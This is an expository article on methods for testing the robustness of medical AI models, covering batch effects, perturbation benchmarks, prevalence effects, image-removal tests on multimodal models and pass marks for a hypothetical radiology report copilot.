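The traditional remedy is stain normalisation, which recolours every slide to match a reference slide. In *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested it in an extreme case. They trained classifiers on normal tissue from one Dutch hospital and tumours from another, then swapped the hospitals for the test. Without normalisation, the AUC of existing pathology models fell to nearly zero, which means that the classifiers had learned to recognise the hospital and got almost every case backwards. Normalisation improved the results only partially. When the experiment was repeated on lung cancer, no normalised model had an AUC above 0.5, the level of guessing.

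Zhang, Wu and colleagues also ran a more ordinary test, training on data from some hospitals and testing on data from another. Normalisation made little difference in this test and sometimes made the results slightly worse. They were promoting a rival method, but other work also found limits to normalisation. *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025) found that normalisation made the embeddings depend less on the individual slide, as intended, but also less on disease, though the effect on disease was smaller. *SemaNorm* (2026) found that conventional normalisation shifts the embeddings even of models that tolerate stain differences, which suggests that it changes more than colour.

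Batch correction adjusts the embeddings instead of the image. ComBat, a common version, estimates how each hospital shifts and stretches their values and removes that effect. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026), it often helped on one lymph-node dataset but almost always did harm on a breast-cancer dataset. PathoROB's team combined stain normalisation with batch correction, which substantially reduced the errors due to hospital differences but did not eliminate them.

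Fine-tuning the foundation model itself has worked better so far. Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten models and raised their mean index from 0.72 to 0.87, without using slides from any of the five Camelyon hospitals. Performance on other pathology benchmarks mostly rose too. The weakest model, Phikon, reached only 0.63 overall and 0.24 on Camelyon.

Their preprint had no method section as of September 2026, according to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026). That paper offers an open alternative called SPECTRA, which uses PLISM, a dataset where the same spot of tissue appears under many stains and scanners. Training pulls the embeddings of matching spots together and pushes those of different spots apart. After training, six of the seven models scored between 0.888 and 0.909, and the seventh, Phikon-v2, rose from 0.47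 to 0.84.

The SPECTRA team used PathoROB scores to decide which version of each model to keep, so the final scores are probably somewhat inflated. Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, got worse for several models. A hospital that switches to a fine-tuned version may therefore need to reset its thresholds.

### Medical language and knowledge

**Drug names.** Advil is a brand of ibuprofen, so a patient on a blood thinner who asks about Advil should get the same answer as one who asks about ibuprofen. A tester can use a drug dictionary to make such swaps automatically, but a pharmacist should check the list. Tylenol PM, for example, contains acetaminophen and diphenhydramine, an antihistamine that causes drowsiness. Replacing "Tylenol PM" with "acetaminophen" in a case about a confused elderly patient would remove the most likely cause of the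 confusion.

**Negated findings.** "No fever" and "without fever" mean the same thing, so swapping them should not change the model's answer. "Denies fever" and "afebrile" are not quite equivalent, since the first reports what the patient said and the second reports a measurement. A tester can also remove the negation. If "no penicillin allergy" becomes "penicillin allergy", amoxicillin is no longer a safe recommendation, and a model that still recommends it fails the test. This second test is needed because a model that ignores allergies would pass every rewording test.

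In July 2026, Zhao and Yang tested how robust LLMs are to lay terms and false claims in prompts (*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*). They took 100 items from each of three datasets: research questions with a supporting passage (PubMedQA), medical exam questions (MedQA), and tweets to classify as for, against or neutral towards COVID-19 vaccines.

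The lay version replaces medical terms with everyday ones from a consumer health vocabulary. The other version puts a false health claim in front of the item and adds a note that the claim is unsupported. Software chose each claim for its word overlap with the item. The table shows each model's accuracy over all 300 items.

| Model | Original | False claim | Lay wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 69.7% | 67.3% | 68.0% |
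| Mistral-7B | 57.7% | 45.3% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.0% | 54.0% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 66.0% | 58.0% | 66.0% |
| Average | 63.4% | 56.2% | 61.9% |

The false claims lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and the lay wording by 1.4. Out of 1,200 answers per condition, that is 86 fewer correct answers with the false claims and 17 fewer with lay wording. More answers changed than these totals show. GPT-4.1-nano and Qwen2.5-7B each had a flip rate of about 19.5% with the false claims.

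The overall average loss depends heavily on the tweets and falls to 4.6 points without them. The false claims lowered scores by an average of 12.3 points on the tweets, 5.8 on the research questions and 3.5 on the exam questions. All four models misidentified the stance of a pro-vaccine tweet that followed the claim that natural immunity is always better than immunity from a vaccine. They may have confused the claim's stance with the tweet's, which is a different error from believing the claim.

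The study also had no condition with a true or neutral sentence before the item, so some of the loss may come from the extra text rather than its falsehood. In one case, three models changed from the correct "yes" to "maybe" when a claim about intensive-care triage preceded a question about lung-cancer survival.

With only 100 items per dataset, small differences between models could easily be due to chance. Zhao and Yang write that the confidence intervals for the original and false-claim conditions do not overlap, but their figures show this only for Mistral. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real effect, since the models answered the same items in both conditions, but Zhao and Yang report no paired comparison. All four models were small and are now old, so the results are weak evidence about the best current systems. They are more relevant to a health service that runs a small model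 on its own computers.

The lay-wording result may understate the problem for real patients. The software replaced only single terms in its vocabulary, but patients also leave things out, ramble and misjudge which symptoms matter.

### Patient groups

To test for bias, a tester changes a patient's age, sex or ethnicity and keeps the rest of the case the same. The hard part is deciding when the model's answer should stay the same.

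| Case | Change | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected broken ankle, which scan to order | White to Black | No |
| Pain low in the abdomen, what to rule out | Man to woman of 25 | Yes, pregnancy and ovarian causes become possible |
| New headache with a tender scalp | Age 25 to age 75 | Yes, an inflamed artery that can cause blindness becomes likely enough to check |
| Dose of a drug given by weight | 50 kg to 100 kg | Yes, the dose doubles |

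Clinicians' answers also change over time. For years, US laboratories adjusted a common estimate of kidney function if the patient was Black, until a revised formula removed race in 2021. A model that correctly uses the new formula would now be marked wrong under an answer key written before then.

Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 150 exam questions with each of six demographic descriptions placed before them, combining male or female with White, Black or Hispanic. Six language models changed their answers in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons with the original question, or 20.3%. MedGemma 27B changed its answers least often, in 16.0% of its comparisons.

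That figure does not measure bias, because many of the altered cases made no sense. The software made the patient 45 whenever the question did not open with an age, so a case about a newborn could begin with a 45-year-old. It also added a patient to statistics questions that had none. No clinician identified the cases in which a change of answer was justified. A physician check like the one in Gourabathina and colleagues' triage study would have done so.

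Deb Purkayastha and colleagues also asked each model to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a different answer correct. One question asked for a dose of heparin, a blood thinner, for a 50 kg patient. The correct dose was 60 ml/kg × 50 kg × 0.5 units/ml = 1,500 units. MedGemma 27B changed the weight to 100 kg, which made 3,000 units correct. Other software rated only 25.3% of all 900 attempts as successful. MedGemma 27B answered 87.1% of the original questions correctly but succeeded in only 63.3% of its attempts, so a model can answer correctly without reliably identifying the facts that the answer depends on.

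### Prevalence

Epidemiological tests leave each case as it is and change the mix of cases. A clinician who sees an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be right, which is the positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Take a system with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. Among 1,000 patients it gives these results:

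| Prevalence | Ill patients | Correct alarms | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 12% | 120 | 108 | 88 | 55% |
| 5% | 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 1% | 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

To keep half of its alarms right at a prevalence of 1%, the system would need a specificity of about 99.1%.

One hospital's results with a brain-bleed detector built into a CT scanner come close to the second row. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model* reports sensitivity and specificity of at least 90%, bleeds in roughly 12% of patients, and a PPV of 56.7%. A buyer who knew the local prevalence could have predicted this PPV before installing the product.

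The formula treats sensitivity and specificity as fixed, but they may change from one clinic to another. A clinic with low prevalence often sees earlier and milder disease, which is harder to detect, so the real PPV can be lower than the calculated one. The calculation is enough to decide whether a product is worth considering, but checking the assumption requires a sample of local patients.

### Cost, coverage and realism

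The main practical objection to domain-specific tests is the work and money they require. Someone has to know the mechanism, build the simulation or gather the cases, and pay clinicians to check them. PLISM alone required many combinations of tissue, stain and scanner. However, the prevalence calculation costs nothing, and much of the work for other tests can be shared. Both the staining test and SPECTRA reuse PLISM, and Schoenpflug and colleagues released their measurements and code. Their study took 444 hours of GPU time, including training 300 models.

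Narrow coverage is harder to overcome. The staining test leaves out folded tissue, air bubbles, poor focus and how long a sample spent in preservative. Grisi and colleagues' margin can detect only influences that someone has already labelled, such as the hospital. General tests can fill some of these gaps, such as poor focus. One advantage of a narrow test is that a failure points to its cause. If a model fails on pale slides, the laboratory can adjust its staining, which is much cheaper than buying a scanner.

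Simulated faults also don't always resemble real ones. In *AI in motion*, simulated movement in MRI scans looked much like real movement within a single slice (similarity scores of 3.6 to 3.8), but less so from one slice to the next (2.6 to 3.1). Real movement affected some slices more than others, while the simulation put the same fault in every slice. *Image-Domain CT Metal Artifact Reduction Using an Endpoint-Conditioned Diffusion Bridge* (2026) warns that results on simulated metal may not carry over to patients, whose implants, anatomy and scanners vary.

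The best reply is to compare the simulation with some real examples, as the MRI study did, and correct it where they differ. If the test used only real cases from another hospital, a drop in accuracy could come from differences in either patients or equipment. In pathology, a hospital about to replace its slide scanner can avoid this problem by scanning a few dozen old slides on both machines, which produces real pairs of images with known diagnoses. This is much harder for CT, because a second scan exposes the patient to a second dose of radiation.

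## Benchmarks that run both kinds of test

Domain-specific tests cost more than general ones, so a hospital could save money if general tests identified the same weak models. Checking this requires running both kinds on the same models. PathoROB includes only domain-specific tests, but a few other benchmarks, mostly for medical images, include both.

### Errors relative to a reference model

*MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) adapts the ImageNet-C method to medicine. It corrupts the test images of 12 public datasets covering nine types of imaging, at five severity levels, with corruptions chosen to suit each dataset. For example, skin images get motion blur and the dark corners that a dermatoscope (a skin magnifier) can leave, while tissue slides get air bubbles and stray deposits of stain.

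Their scores start from balanced error, which is 1 minus balanced accuracy. In a dataset where 90% of patients are healthy, a model that calls everyone healthy has an ordinary error of 10% but a balanced error of 50%. The first score follows ImageNet-C, with sums over the five levels:

BE = (sum of the model's errors) ÷ (sum of AlexNet's errors)

A second score, the relative balanced error, counts only the errors that corruption added:

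rBE = (sum of the model's errors − 5 × its clean error) ÷ (sum of AlexNet's errors − 5 × its clean error)

Di Salvo and colleagues average each score over the corruptions and multiply by 100, so AlexNet again scores 100. Suppose corruption raises a model's error from 10% to 20% at every level, and AlexNet's from 30% to 40%. The model's BE is 50, because its error under corruption is half of AlexNet's. Its rBE is 100, because corruption raised both models' errors by ten percentage points.

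The table shows the averages over all 12 datasets. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, and the other four are convolutional networks, an older design.

| Network | Balanced accuracy, clean | Balanced accuracy, corrupted | Points lost | BE | rBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% | 15.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet50 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 19.2 | 131.5 | 166.1 |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 20.4 | 114.8 | 148.4 |
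| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 14.6 | 93.0 | 114.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.9% | 72.0% | 6.9 | 76.3 | 59.9 |

ResNet-50 did much better than AlexNet on ImageNet-C's photographs, but it came last on this benchmark. Di Salvo and colleagues suggest that the size of the training sets may matter, and the smallest has only 546 images. Medical faults are a less likely explanation because the benchmark contains few of them. Only eight of the 12 datasets have any corruption classed as task-specific, and for five of those it is gamma correction, a brightness adjustment that most photo editors offer. Because the ranking changed even though most of the corruptions were general, a hospital should run general tests on its own kind of images and not rely on a model's results with photographs.

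Scores of this kind are easy to misread. VGG16 lost fewer points than AlexNet, yet its rBE is worse. This can happen because rBE averages the ratios of a network's losses to AlexNet's, so corruptions that barely affect AlexNet can dominate the result. If AlexNet loses 1 point to one corruption and 20 to another, and a second network loses 3 and 15, the second network loses less in total. But its ratios are 3 and 0.75, which average to an rBE of about 188.

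The scores also can't be used to compare how much harm each family of corruptions does, because AlexNet gets 100 for every family, however many errors it makes. Di Salvo and colleagues write that task-specific corruptions had the least impact on ResNet50, DenseNet121 and ViT-B/16. In their table, however, the three networks with their lowest BE for task-specific corruptions are ResNet50, DenseNet121 and VGG16. ViT-B/16 had its lowest BE for noise (50, against 71 for task-specific corruptions). A low BE means only that a network made few errors compared with AlexNet.

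The same problem arises with other reference models. Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, measured errors against those of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. On one set of blood-cell images, their own model, RobustMedCLIP, made 24% as many errors as CLIP when the images were clean and 70% as many when they were corrupted. It had the best corrupted score of the five models, even though it lost more than half of its lead over CLIP. On photographs of the retina, BioMedCLIP made 364% as many errors as CLIP on clean images and 372% as many on corrupted ones, so nearly all of the gap was there before the images were corrupted.

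Imam and colleagues used two collections of images, one of them from MedMNIST-C, but they report the same seven general corruptions for both, so their results don't compare general tests with medical ones. The results do show again how much a ranking depends on the images. Of the five models, UniMedCLIP had the worst score on corrupted mammograms and the best on corrupted breast ultrasound images.

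### Training on the faults in the test

Developers often use data augmentation, randomly altering training images so that a model learns to ignore the alterations. Di Salvo and colleagues compared several versions on a small network, ResNet18. Without augmentation, ResNet18 had an average AUC of 84.1 out of 100 on the corrupted images. RandAugment, which applies general edits such as changes of colour and sharpness, raised this by 3.9 points, while augmentation with MedMNIST-C's own corruptions raised it by 9.2.

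The second network had an advantage because it had trained on the corruptions in the test. Di Salvo and colleagues therefore sorted the corruptions into five families (digital, noise, blur, colour and task-specific) and tested the network only on families left out of its training. The gain fell from 9.2 points to 4.0, almost the same as RandAugment's, so more than half of the original gain came from training on the tested families. Of the 12 datasets, RandAugment did better on six, the targeted corruptions did better on five, and they tied on one. The comparison slightly favours RandAugment, because its edits include brightness and contrast, which are also in the test.

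A high score may mean that the model was trained on the tested faults, as can happen when models trained on web images are tested on ImageNet-C. Testers should therefore include some faults that the vendor hasn't seen.

*RobustMedSAM* shows how far this effect can go. The model of that name does segmentation, which means drawing the outline of an organ or lesion. Its developers measured the results with the Dice score:

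Dice = 2 × (area shared by the two outlines) ÷ (area of the model's outline + area of the correct one)

The protocol combines general and domain-specific tests, and scores a perfect outline as 1. It applies four general degradations to every type of image: Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur, and changes in contrast and brightness. Eleven others, such as step-like movement for CT and MRI, apply only to particular types.

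On degraded images, RobustMedSAM achieved a Dice score of 0.719, compared with 0.613 for SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model from Meta. This gain is much larger than the 0.008 that SAM lost to degradation, since SAM scored only 0.621 on clean images. RobustMedSAM scored 0.620 on clean images, about 0.10 lower than on degraded ones. During training, the developers had corrected its outlines only on degraded images. A hospital with good images would have gained nothing by switching from SAM to RobustMedSAM. The developers also acknowledge that none of the other models had trained on these degradations.

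SAM's score fell by an average of 0.008 on degraded images, but it fell more on prostate MRI, from 0.639 to 0.593. On three of the six datasets, SAM scored slightly higher with degraded images.

These differences are all much smaller than the effect of how the user marks the target. SAM and its descendants need a prompt, either a few clicks on the structure or a box drawn around it. On degraded images, MedSAM, a medical version of SAM trained only with boxes, scored 0.201 with three clicks and 0.801 with a box. Testers who perturb only the images would miss this, so the test also needs to copy how clinicians will use the tool.

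### Whether medical faults do more damage

A tester has to make two families of perturbations equally strong before comparing the damage they cause. Otherwise, heavy noise will look worse than a faint metal streak simply because the tester made the noise stronger.

Cui and colleagues match the severity of perturbations in their benchmark, MedFM-Robust, by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images patch by patch. Identical images score 1. A perturbed image must have an SSIM of 0.90–0.98 with the original at severity level 1, and 0.50–0.59 at level 5. Software adjusts the strength of each perturbation until the SSIM falls in the right range. Some perturbations never reach the highest level, so the software stops after a fixed number of attempts.

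This is fairer than choosing strengths by eye, but equal SSIM does not mean equal difficulty for a clinician. Rotating a scan by a few degrees can lower its SSIM a lot because the pixels no longer line up, yet a radiologist would read it the same way. A bubble over the edge of a polyp changes only a small part of the image, so SSIM stays high even if the bubble hides the polyp's outline. To reach level 5, the software might have to cover the image with more bubbles than any endoscopist would accept.

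For each family and severity level, Cui and colleagues then calculate the mean drop:

mean drop = sum over the family's perturbations of (clean score − perturbed score) ÷ number of perturbations in the family

The 12 base perturbations are three kinds of noise, six kinds of image degradation (such as blur and JPEG compression), and three geometric changes (rotation, scaling and shifting). The medical perturbations include acoustic shadows in ultrasound and reflections in endoscopy.

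For segmentation, Cui and colleagues report that 9 of the 15 most damaging perturbations were medical, and conclude that standard robustness benchmarks may underestimate the risks. Nine is what one would expect if the medical perturbations were no worse than the others. It is 60% of the 15, while 70% of the whole benchmark is medical (28 of 40 perturbations). The fairer comparison is with the 19 types that they used for segmentation. At least nine of those must have been medical and at least six general, so the medical share was between 47% and 68%, and a random choice of 15 would include between seven and ten medical perturbations on average. A place among the worst 15 also means little, because only four of the 19 types fall outside that group.

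The average drops are better evidence. Cui and colleagues tested 11 versions of two segmentation models, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, each adapted in a different way. They scored the outlines by intersection over union (IoU), the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. The table shows their results averaged over the 11 versions, in hundredths of IoU.

| Images | Drop from base perturbations | Drop from medical perturbations | Versions with the larger drop from base perturbations |
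|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 3.9 | 3.3 | 5 of 11 |
| Brain tumours on MRI | 2.2 | 1.0 | 10 of 11 |
| Optic disc, for glaucoma | 2.9 | 4.6 | 0 of 11 |
| Optic cup, for glaucoma | 0.8 | 2.6 | 0 of 11 |
| Polyps in endoscopy | 4.2 | 3.4 | 10 of 11 |
| All | 2.8 | 3.0 | 25 of 55 |

Overall, the two families reduced performance by almost the same amount. The medical perturbations reduced it more for both parts of the eye, while the base ones reduced it more for brain tumours and polyps. The method used to adapt the model mattered more than the family of perturbation. Across all the tests, the mean drop was 2.5 points after full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight in the model, and 4.8 points after LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added weights.

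Results differed on other tasks. When Cui and colleagues had five models answer questions about images, motion blur and Gaussian blur did the most damage, lowering accuracy by around 8 points. Medical perturbations such as X-ray artefacts had a moderate effect. When the task was to draw a box around a named structure, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise were the most damaging, lowering scores by about 33 points each.

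The models also differed widely on the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy on clean images, at 67.0%, but lost 36.1 points, while MedGemma lost 3.1. A 36-point loss for one model is hard to reconcile with a loss of around 8 points from the worst perturbation. The smaller figure probably excludes Gemini or covers milder severity levels. Google has since replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o-mini, another of the five models.

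Image captions seemed the most robust output, with losses below 0.025 on BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference text. But BLEU is a poor guide to medical errors, because a caption that changes "no fracture" to "fracture" still shares most of its words with the reference.

A tally such as "9 of 15" also depends on who classifies the perturbations. Cui and colleagues count speckle noise and motion blur as base perturbations, while *RobustMedSAM* applies each only to certain types of image.

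### Removing, reordering and replacing

A Microsoft team tested whether models use medical images at all, rather than how well they handle images damaged by noise or blur. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, a preprint that *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, multiple-choice questions with medical images from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Newer models have since replaced all six.

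Most of the tests required little or no medical knowledge. In the simplest test, Gu and colleagues removed the images. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA questions. A model can evidently answer many of the JAMA questions from the text alone, so a high score on them is weak evidence that it can read images.

A fall in accuracy is hard to interpret if some questions don't need the image. Gu and colleagues selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without it. Often the text was just "What is the diagnosis?" Without the images, GPT-5 still got 37.7% right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 37.1%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options. GPT-4o got 3.4%, mainly because it often refused to answer, which is the safest response when a scan fails to load.

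Two further tests suggest that GPT-5's extra correct answers came from clues in the original set of options. Shuffling the options lowered its accuracy without images from 37.7% to 32.0%, a difference of ten questions. Replacing the four wrong options with options from unrelated questions lowered it to 20.0%, the accuracy expected from guessing. GPT-5 may have memorized published questions or used patterns in how question writers choose wrong answers.

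With the images present, GPT-5's accuracy rose under the same changes, from 66.3% to 70.9% after shuffling and to 90.9% when the wrong options were irrelevant and easy to rule out. Gu and colleagues report only accuracy, so some answers may have changed from right to wrong even as overall accuracy rose.

The last test needed medical knowledge. For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues kept the text but replaced the image with one of the same part of the body that showed a different disease from among the answer options. This changed the correct answer, so a model that gave the original answer was wrong. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%.

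Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that models had learned to pair particular images with particular answers. That is plausible, since the original questions are publicly available. But they acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to read. In one of their examples, the new image was meant to show a cerebral aneurysm, and all five models tested answered "Paget disease", which was neither the old answer nor the new one. A misleading image seems a better explanation for this than five models having memorized the original. Even after the swap, GPT-5 was right far more often than chance would explain, so it must have been using the images to some extent.

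The table shows how the general and medical changes affected each model's accuracy, in percentage points. The sixth model, DeepSeek-VL2, was too weak for most of the tests.

| Model | Image removed (NEJM) | Options shuffled, image present | Image of another disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −13.3 | +4.6 | −31.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −14.9 | +2.9 | −33.3 |
| o3 | −13.9 | +2.3 | −24.2 |
| o4-mini | −9.4 | −3.4 | −34.2 |
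| GPT-4o | −29.6 | +0.6 | +5.0 |

Of the models tested, o4-mini lost the least accuracy when the image was removed and the most when the image was changed. GPT-4o had the largest loss in the first test and none in the last, partly because it had answered only 36.7% of the 40 original questions correctly and its accuracy had little room to fall. The results are still consistent with each other, because a model that relies heavily on text will keep much of its accuracy without the image and will miss a change that appears only in the image.

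Gu and colleagues also combine their tests into a single robustness score, which is 1 minus the average fragility across five tests, each measured from 0 to 1. One part of the formula treats a loss of accuracy when the images are removed as fragility. Another treats answering too well without images as fragility, on the questions that need them. A third penalises models for improving when the wrong options become easier, although a capable model should improve in that case. GPT-4o scores about 0.95 and GPT-5 about 0.83, even though GPT-5 was more accurate in every test with an image, so a buyer will learn more from the separate results than from the combined score.

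Later models have shown the same weakness. *An Automated, Contamination-Controlled VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models* describes a test that asked models questions about 3D cancer scans, both with the scan and with a blank input in its place. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but on most sets of questions its accuracy hardly changed without the scan. On one set of lung questions, it was right 73% of the time without the scan and 56% with it. GPT-5.2 lost 12 to 16 points on liver MRI but almost nothing on lung CT. The test doesn't show whether the models had seen similar questions in training or picked up clues from the wording. These models are no longer the newest either, but a blank-image test is easy enough to repeat on every new version.

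### Whether one kind of test can replace the other

General tests could replace medical ones if both ranked models in the same order. Cui and colleagues report the drop from each family of tests for all 11 versions of the segmentation models, which allows a rough check. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two families rank the versions identically, and 0 would mean that the rankings are unrelated.

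| Images | Rank correlation between the two drops |
|---|---|
| Optic disc | 0.96 |
| Skin lesions | 0.93 |
| Polyps in endoscopy | 0.51 |
| Brain tumours on MRI | −0.04 |
| Optic cup | −0.27 |

Running the general perturbations alone would have given nearly the same order for the optic disc and skin lesions, but would not have helped predict the order for brain tumours and the optic cup. The 11 versions come from only two models, and many of the drops differ by a few thousandths of IoU, so chance could account for much of the disagreement on the last two rows.

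The largest mismatches are less likely to be due to chance. On the optic cup, the version of SAM-Med2D adapted with LoRA had the smallest drop of the 11 from base perturbations (0.1 points) and the largest from medical ones (5.6 points). A hospital that ran only general tests would have rated it the most robust, though its low accuracy on clean images would still have been a reason to avoid it. On skin lesions, the same version lost 10.6 points to base perturbations and 4.5 to medical ones, so a hospital that ran only medical tests would have missed the larger drop.

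The two kinds of test are therefore related but not interchangeable, and how closely their results agree depends on the task. Nobody can know in advance how closely they will agree on a new task, so a hospital that wants to drop the medical tests must first run both kinds on a few models and compare the results. Without this comparison, the hospital can still use a general test to reject a model, but not to accept one. If a model's outlines become inaccurate under mild blur, and mild blur occurs in the clinic, the hospital can reject the model before paying anyone to build a medical test.

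It is also unclear which kind of test better predicts failures in real use. MedMNIST-C, MedFM-Robust and the *RobustMedSAM* protocol all use synthetic faults, and none of the three teams compared its scores with the same models' results on images with real faults from a clinic. A hospital could check this with scans it had to repeat. If a patient moved during the first scan but not the second, comparing the model's outputs on the two would show the effect of real movement, which the hospital could then compare with what each kind of test predicted.

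## Choosing the tests for a task and setting pass marks

No hospital can run every general and medical test on every product. Xian and colleagues suggest starting from the intended use. For each task, a team lists the degradations it expects in the clinic and the measure of performance that must hold up under them. This list, called a robustness specification, links each degradation to a test. The idea comes from software engineering, where testers who lack time for every test run the most important ones first.

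The right tests can differ even between similar products. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) compares two studies of neural networks that detect disease in images. One team tested a network for kidney cancer in tissue slides against six kinds of deliberate attack. The other trained a network for tuberculosis in chest X-rays on Chinese patients and tested it on American patients. Neither team's tests would have revealed the weakness the other team was looking for.

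### Realistic faults and distance bounds

The main alternative is to search for the worst change within a fixed distance ε of the original input. Xian and colleagues object that such inputs may not resemble real ones. In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026), an attack that changed each pixel by at most 2.1% cut a diagnostic model's accuracy on 150 cases from 89.3% to 62.0%. The attack used the model itself to calculate these changes, whereas the changes a scanner introduces don't depend on the model. The result matters if someone may tamper with the images, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would fail in ordinary use.

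The two approaches overlap where a realistic fault is also a small one.

| Change | Small distance from the original? | Likely in a clinic? |
|---|---|---|
| "Pateint" for "patient" | Yes | Yes |
| Slight blur | Yes | Yes |
| Noise calculated to fool the model | Yes | No |
| Generic drug name for a brand name | No | Yes |
| Metal streaks across a scan | No | Yes |

A distance-bounded search would miss the last two rows of the table, however long it ran. A list of realistic faults would miss the third row. If outsiders can send inputs to a product, it therefore needs both kinds of test.

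### The MRI report copilot

Xian and colleagues illustrate their proposal with an imagined copilot that drafts radiology reports from MRI scans. Research systems of this kind already exist, such as the one described in *MRI2Rep* (2026), which writes structured reports on liver scans. The copilot's specification has ten lines. Xian and colleagues class scanner information as domain-specific, and paraphrases and off-topic requests as general. The other labels in the table apply the same distinction.

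| Line | What the copilot must handle | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conversations of up to 15 turns, comparing up to five images | General for length, domain-specific for the comparison |
| 2 | Scans from the four largest scanner vendors | Domain-specific |
| 3 | Different acquisition modes, contrast, cropping and resolution | General for cropping and resolution, otherwise domain-specific |
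| 4 | Common imaging artefacts | Domain-specific |
| 5 | The major organs and body sections | Domain-specific |
| 6 | Specialised vocabulary | Domain-specific |
| 7 | Where body parts lie in relation to each other | Domain-specific |
| 8 | The order in which signs of a disease appear | Domain-specific |
| 9 | Paraphrases and typos in the instructions | General |
| 10 | Off-topic requests and images that are not MRI scans | General |

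Most of the list requires medical knowledge, but a tester could start on lines 9 and 10 the same day. On lines 4 and 5, the copilot may refuse if the scan is too poor or does not look like human anatomy. The tester therefore needs both readable and unreadable scans, and must count a refusal on a readable scan as a failure, because otherwise a copilot that refused everything would pass.

Xian and colleagues wrote a similar list for a chatbot that helps people buy over-the-counter medicines. The list combines drug interactions and dose limits with typos and questions about nonexistent drugs. The chatbot must also refuse requests for prescription drugs.

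Both lists describe the product as "extensively tested" under these conditions but give no numbers. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines a robustness claim by the system, the behaviour it must maintain, the condition and the acceptance criterion. Most lines in the copilot's list contain only the system and the condition.

A test condition such as "common imaging artefacts" can be too vague, since it could mean dozens of faults at any strength. Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026) were more precise in *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?*, testing seven faults at five settings each. For ghosting, they weakened every third line of the scan's frequency data, to 70% of its strength at the mildest setting and 45% at the harshest. They compared the outlines that a brain-tumour program drew on clean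 and altered scans. Under ghosting, the average Dice score between the two sets of outlines fell from 0.79 at the mildest setting to 0.69 at the harshest, the largest effect of the seven faults.

A hospital could copy these settings into line 4, but Mielcarz and colleagues chose them by eye and warn that they are not clinical grades of image quality. Radiologists would still have to say which settings resemble the scans they receive. The hospital would also need line 4 even for a product that specialises in brains. Of the five foundation models in the study, the one whose embeddings changed most was trained only on brain MRI, and the most stable was trained on many organs.

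### Two lines written out as tests

Here is how a hospital might complete lines 2 and 9. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Scanner vendor (line 2) | Paraphrases and typos (line 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 800 scans from hospitals that supplied no training data, with a similar mix of body parts and diagnoses for each vendor | 600 scans, each with a radiologist's typed request |
| Perturbation | The change of scanner itself | One paraphrase and one version with typos for each request |
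| Metric | Share of reports without a clinically important error | Drop in that share, plus the flip rate for findings |
| Number of cases | 200 per vendor | 600 pairs for each kind of change |
| Pass mark | At least 180 of 200 for every vendor | The 95% interval around the drop ends below 5 points for each kind of change |

Radiologists who do not know the vendor or the wording should judge the reports. Automatic scores are cheaper, but some of those that Xian and colleagues list for reports measure shared wording and can miss a dropped "no". RadGraph F1 is a better choice for a first screening because it compares the medical findings in two reports and how those findings relate to each other.

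For the vendor test, the pass mark of 180 correct reports out of 200 is 90%, with a 95% interval that starts just above 85%. A copilot must reach this mark on all four vendors' scans. If its true accuracy is 90% for every vendor, it has close to a 50% chance of passing each part, but only about a 10% chance of passing all four. It would need a true accuracy of about 93% to have an 84% chance of passing all four. A hospital that would accept 90% accuracy should therefore set a lower mark or use more scans.

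The main risk in the typo test is an edit that changes the request. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) gives rules that prevent most such edits. Its software never alters negations, words for quantity or direction, anything containing a digit, or words shorter than four letters. Each typo changes one character in a word, but never the first or last. Two people checked 300 questions altered by typos and other surface changes and found that all had kept their meaning. For paraphrases, *GAPS* (2025) describes a benchmark that requires every medical entity, number and qualifier to stay the same and automatically rejects versions that change any of them.

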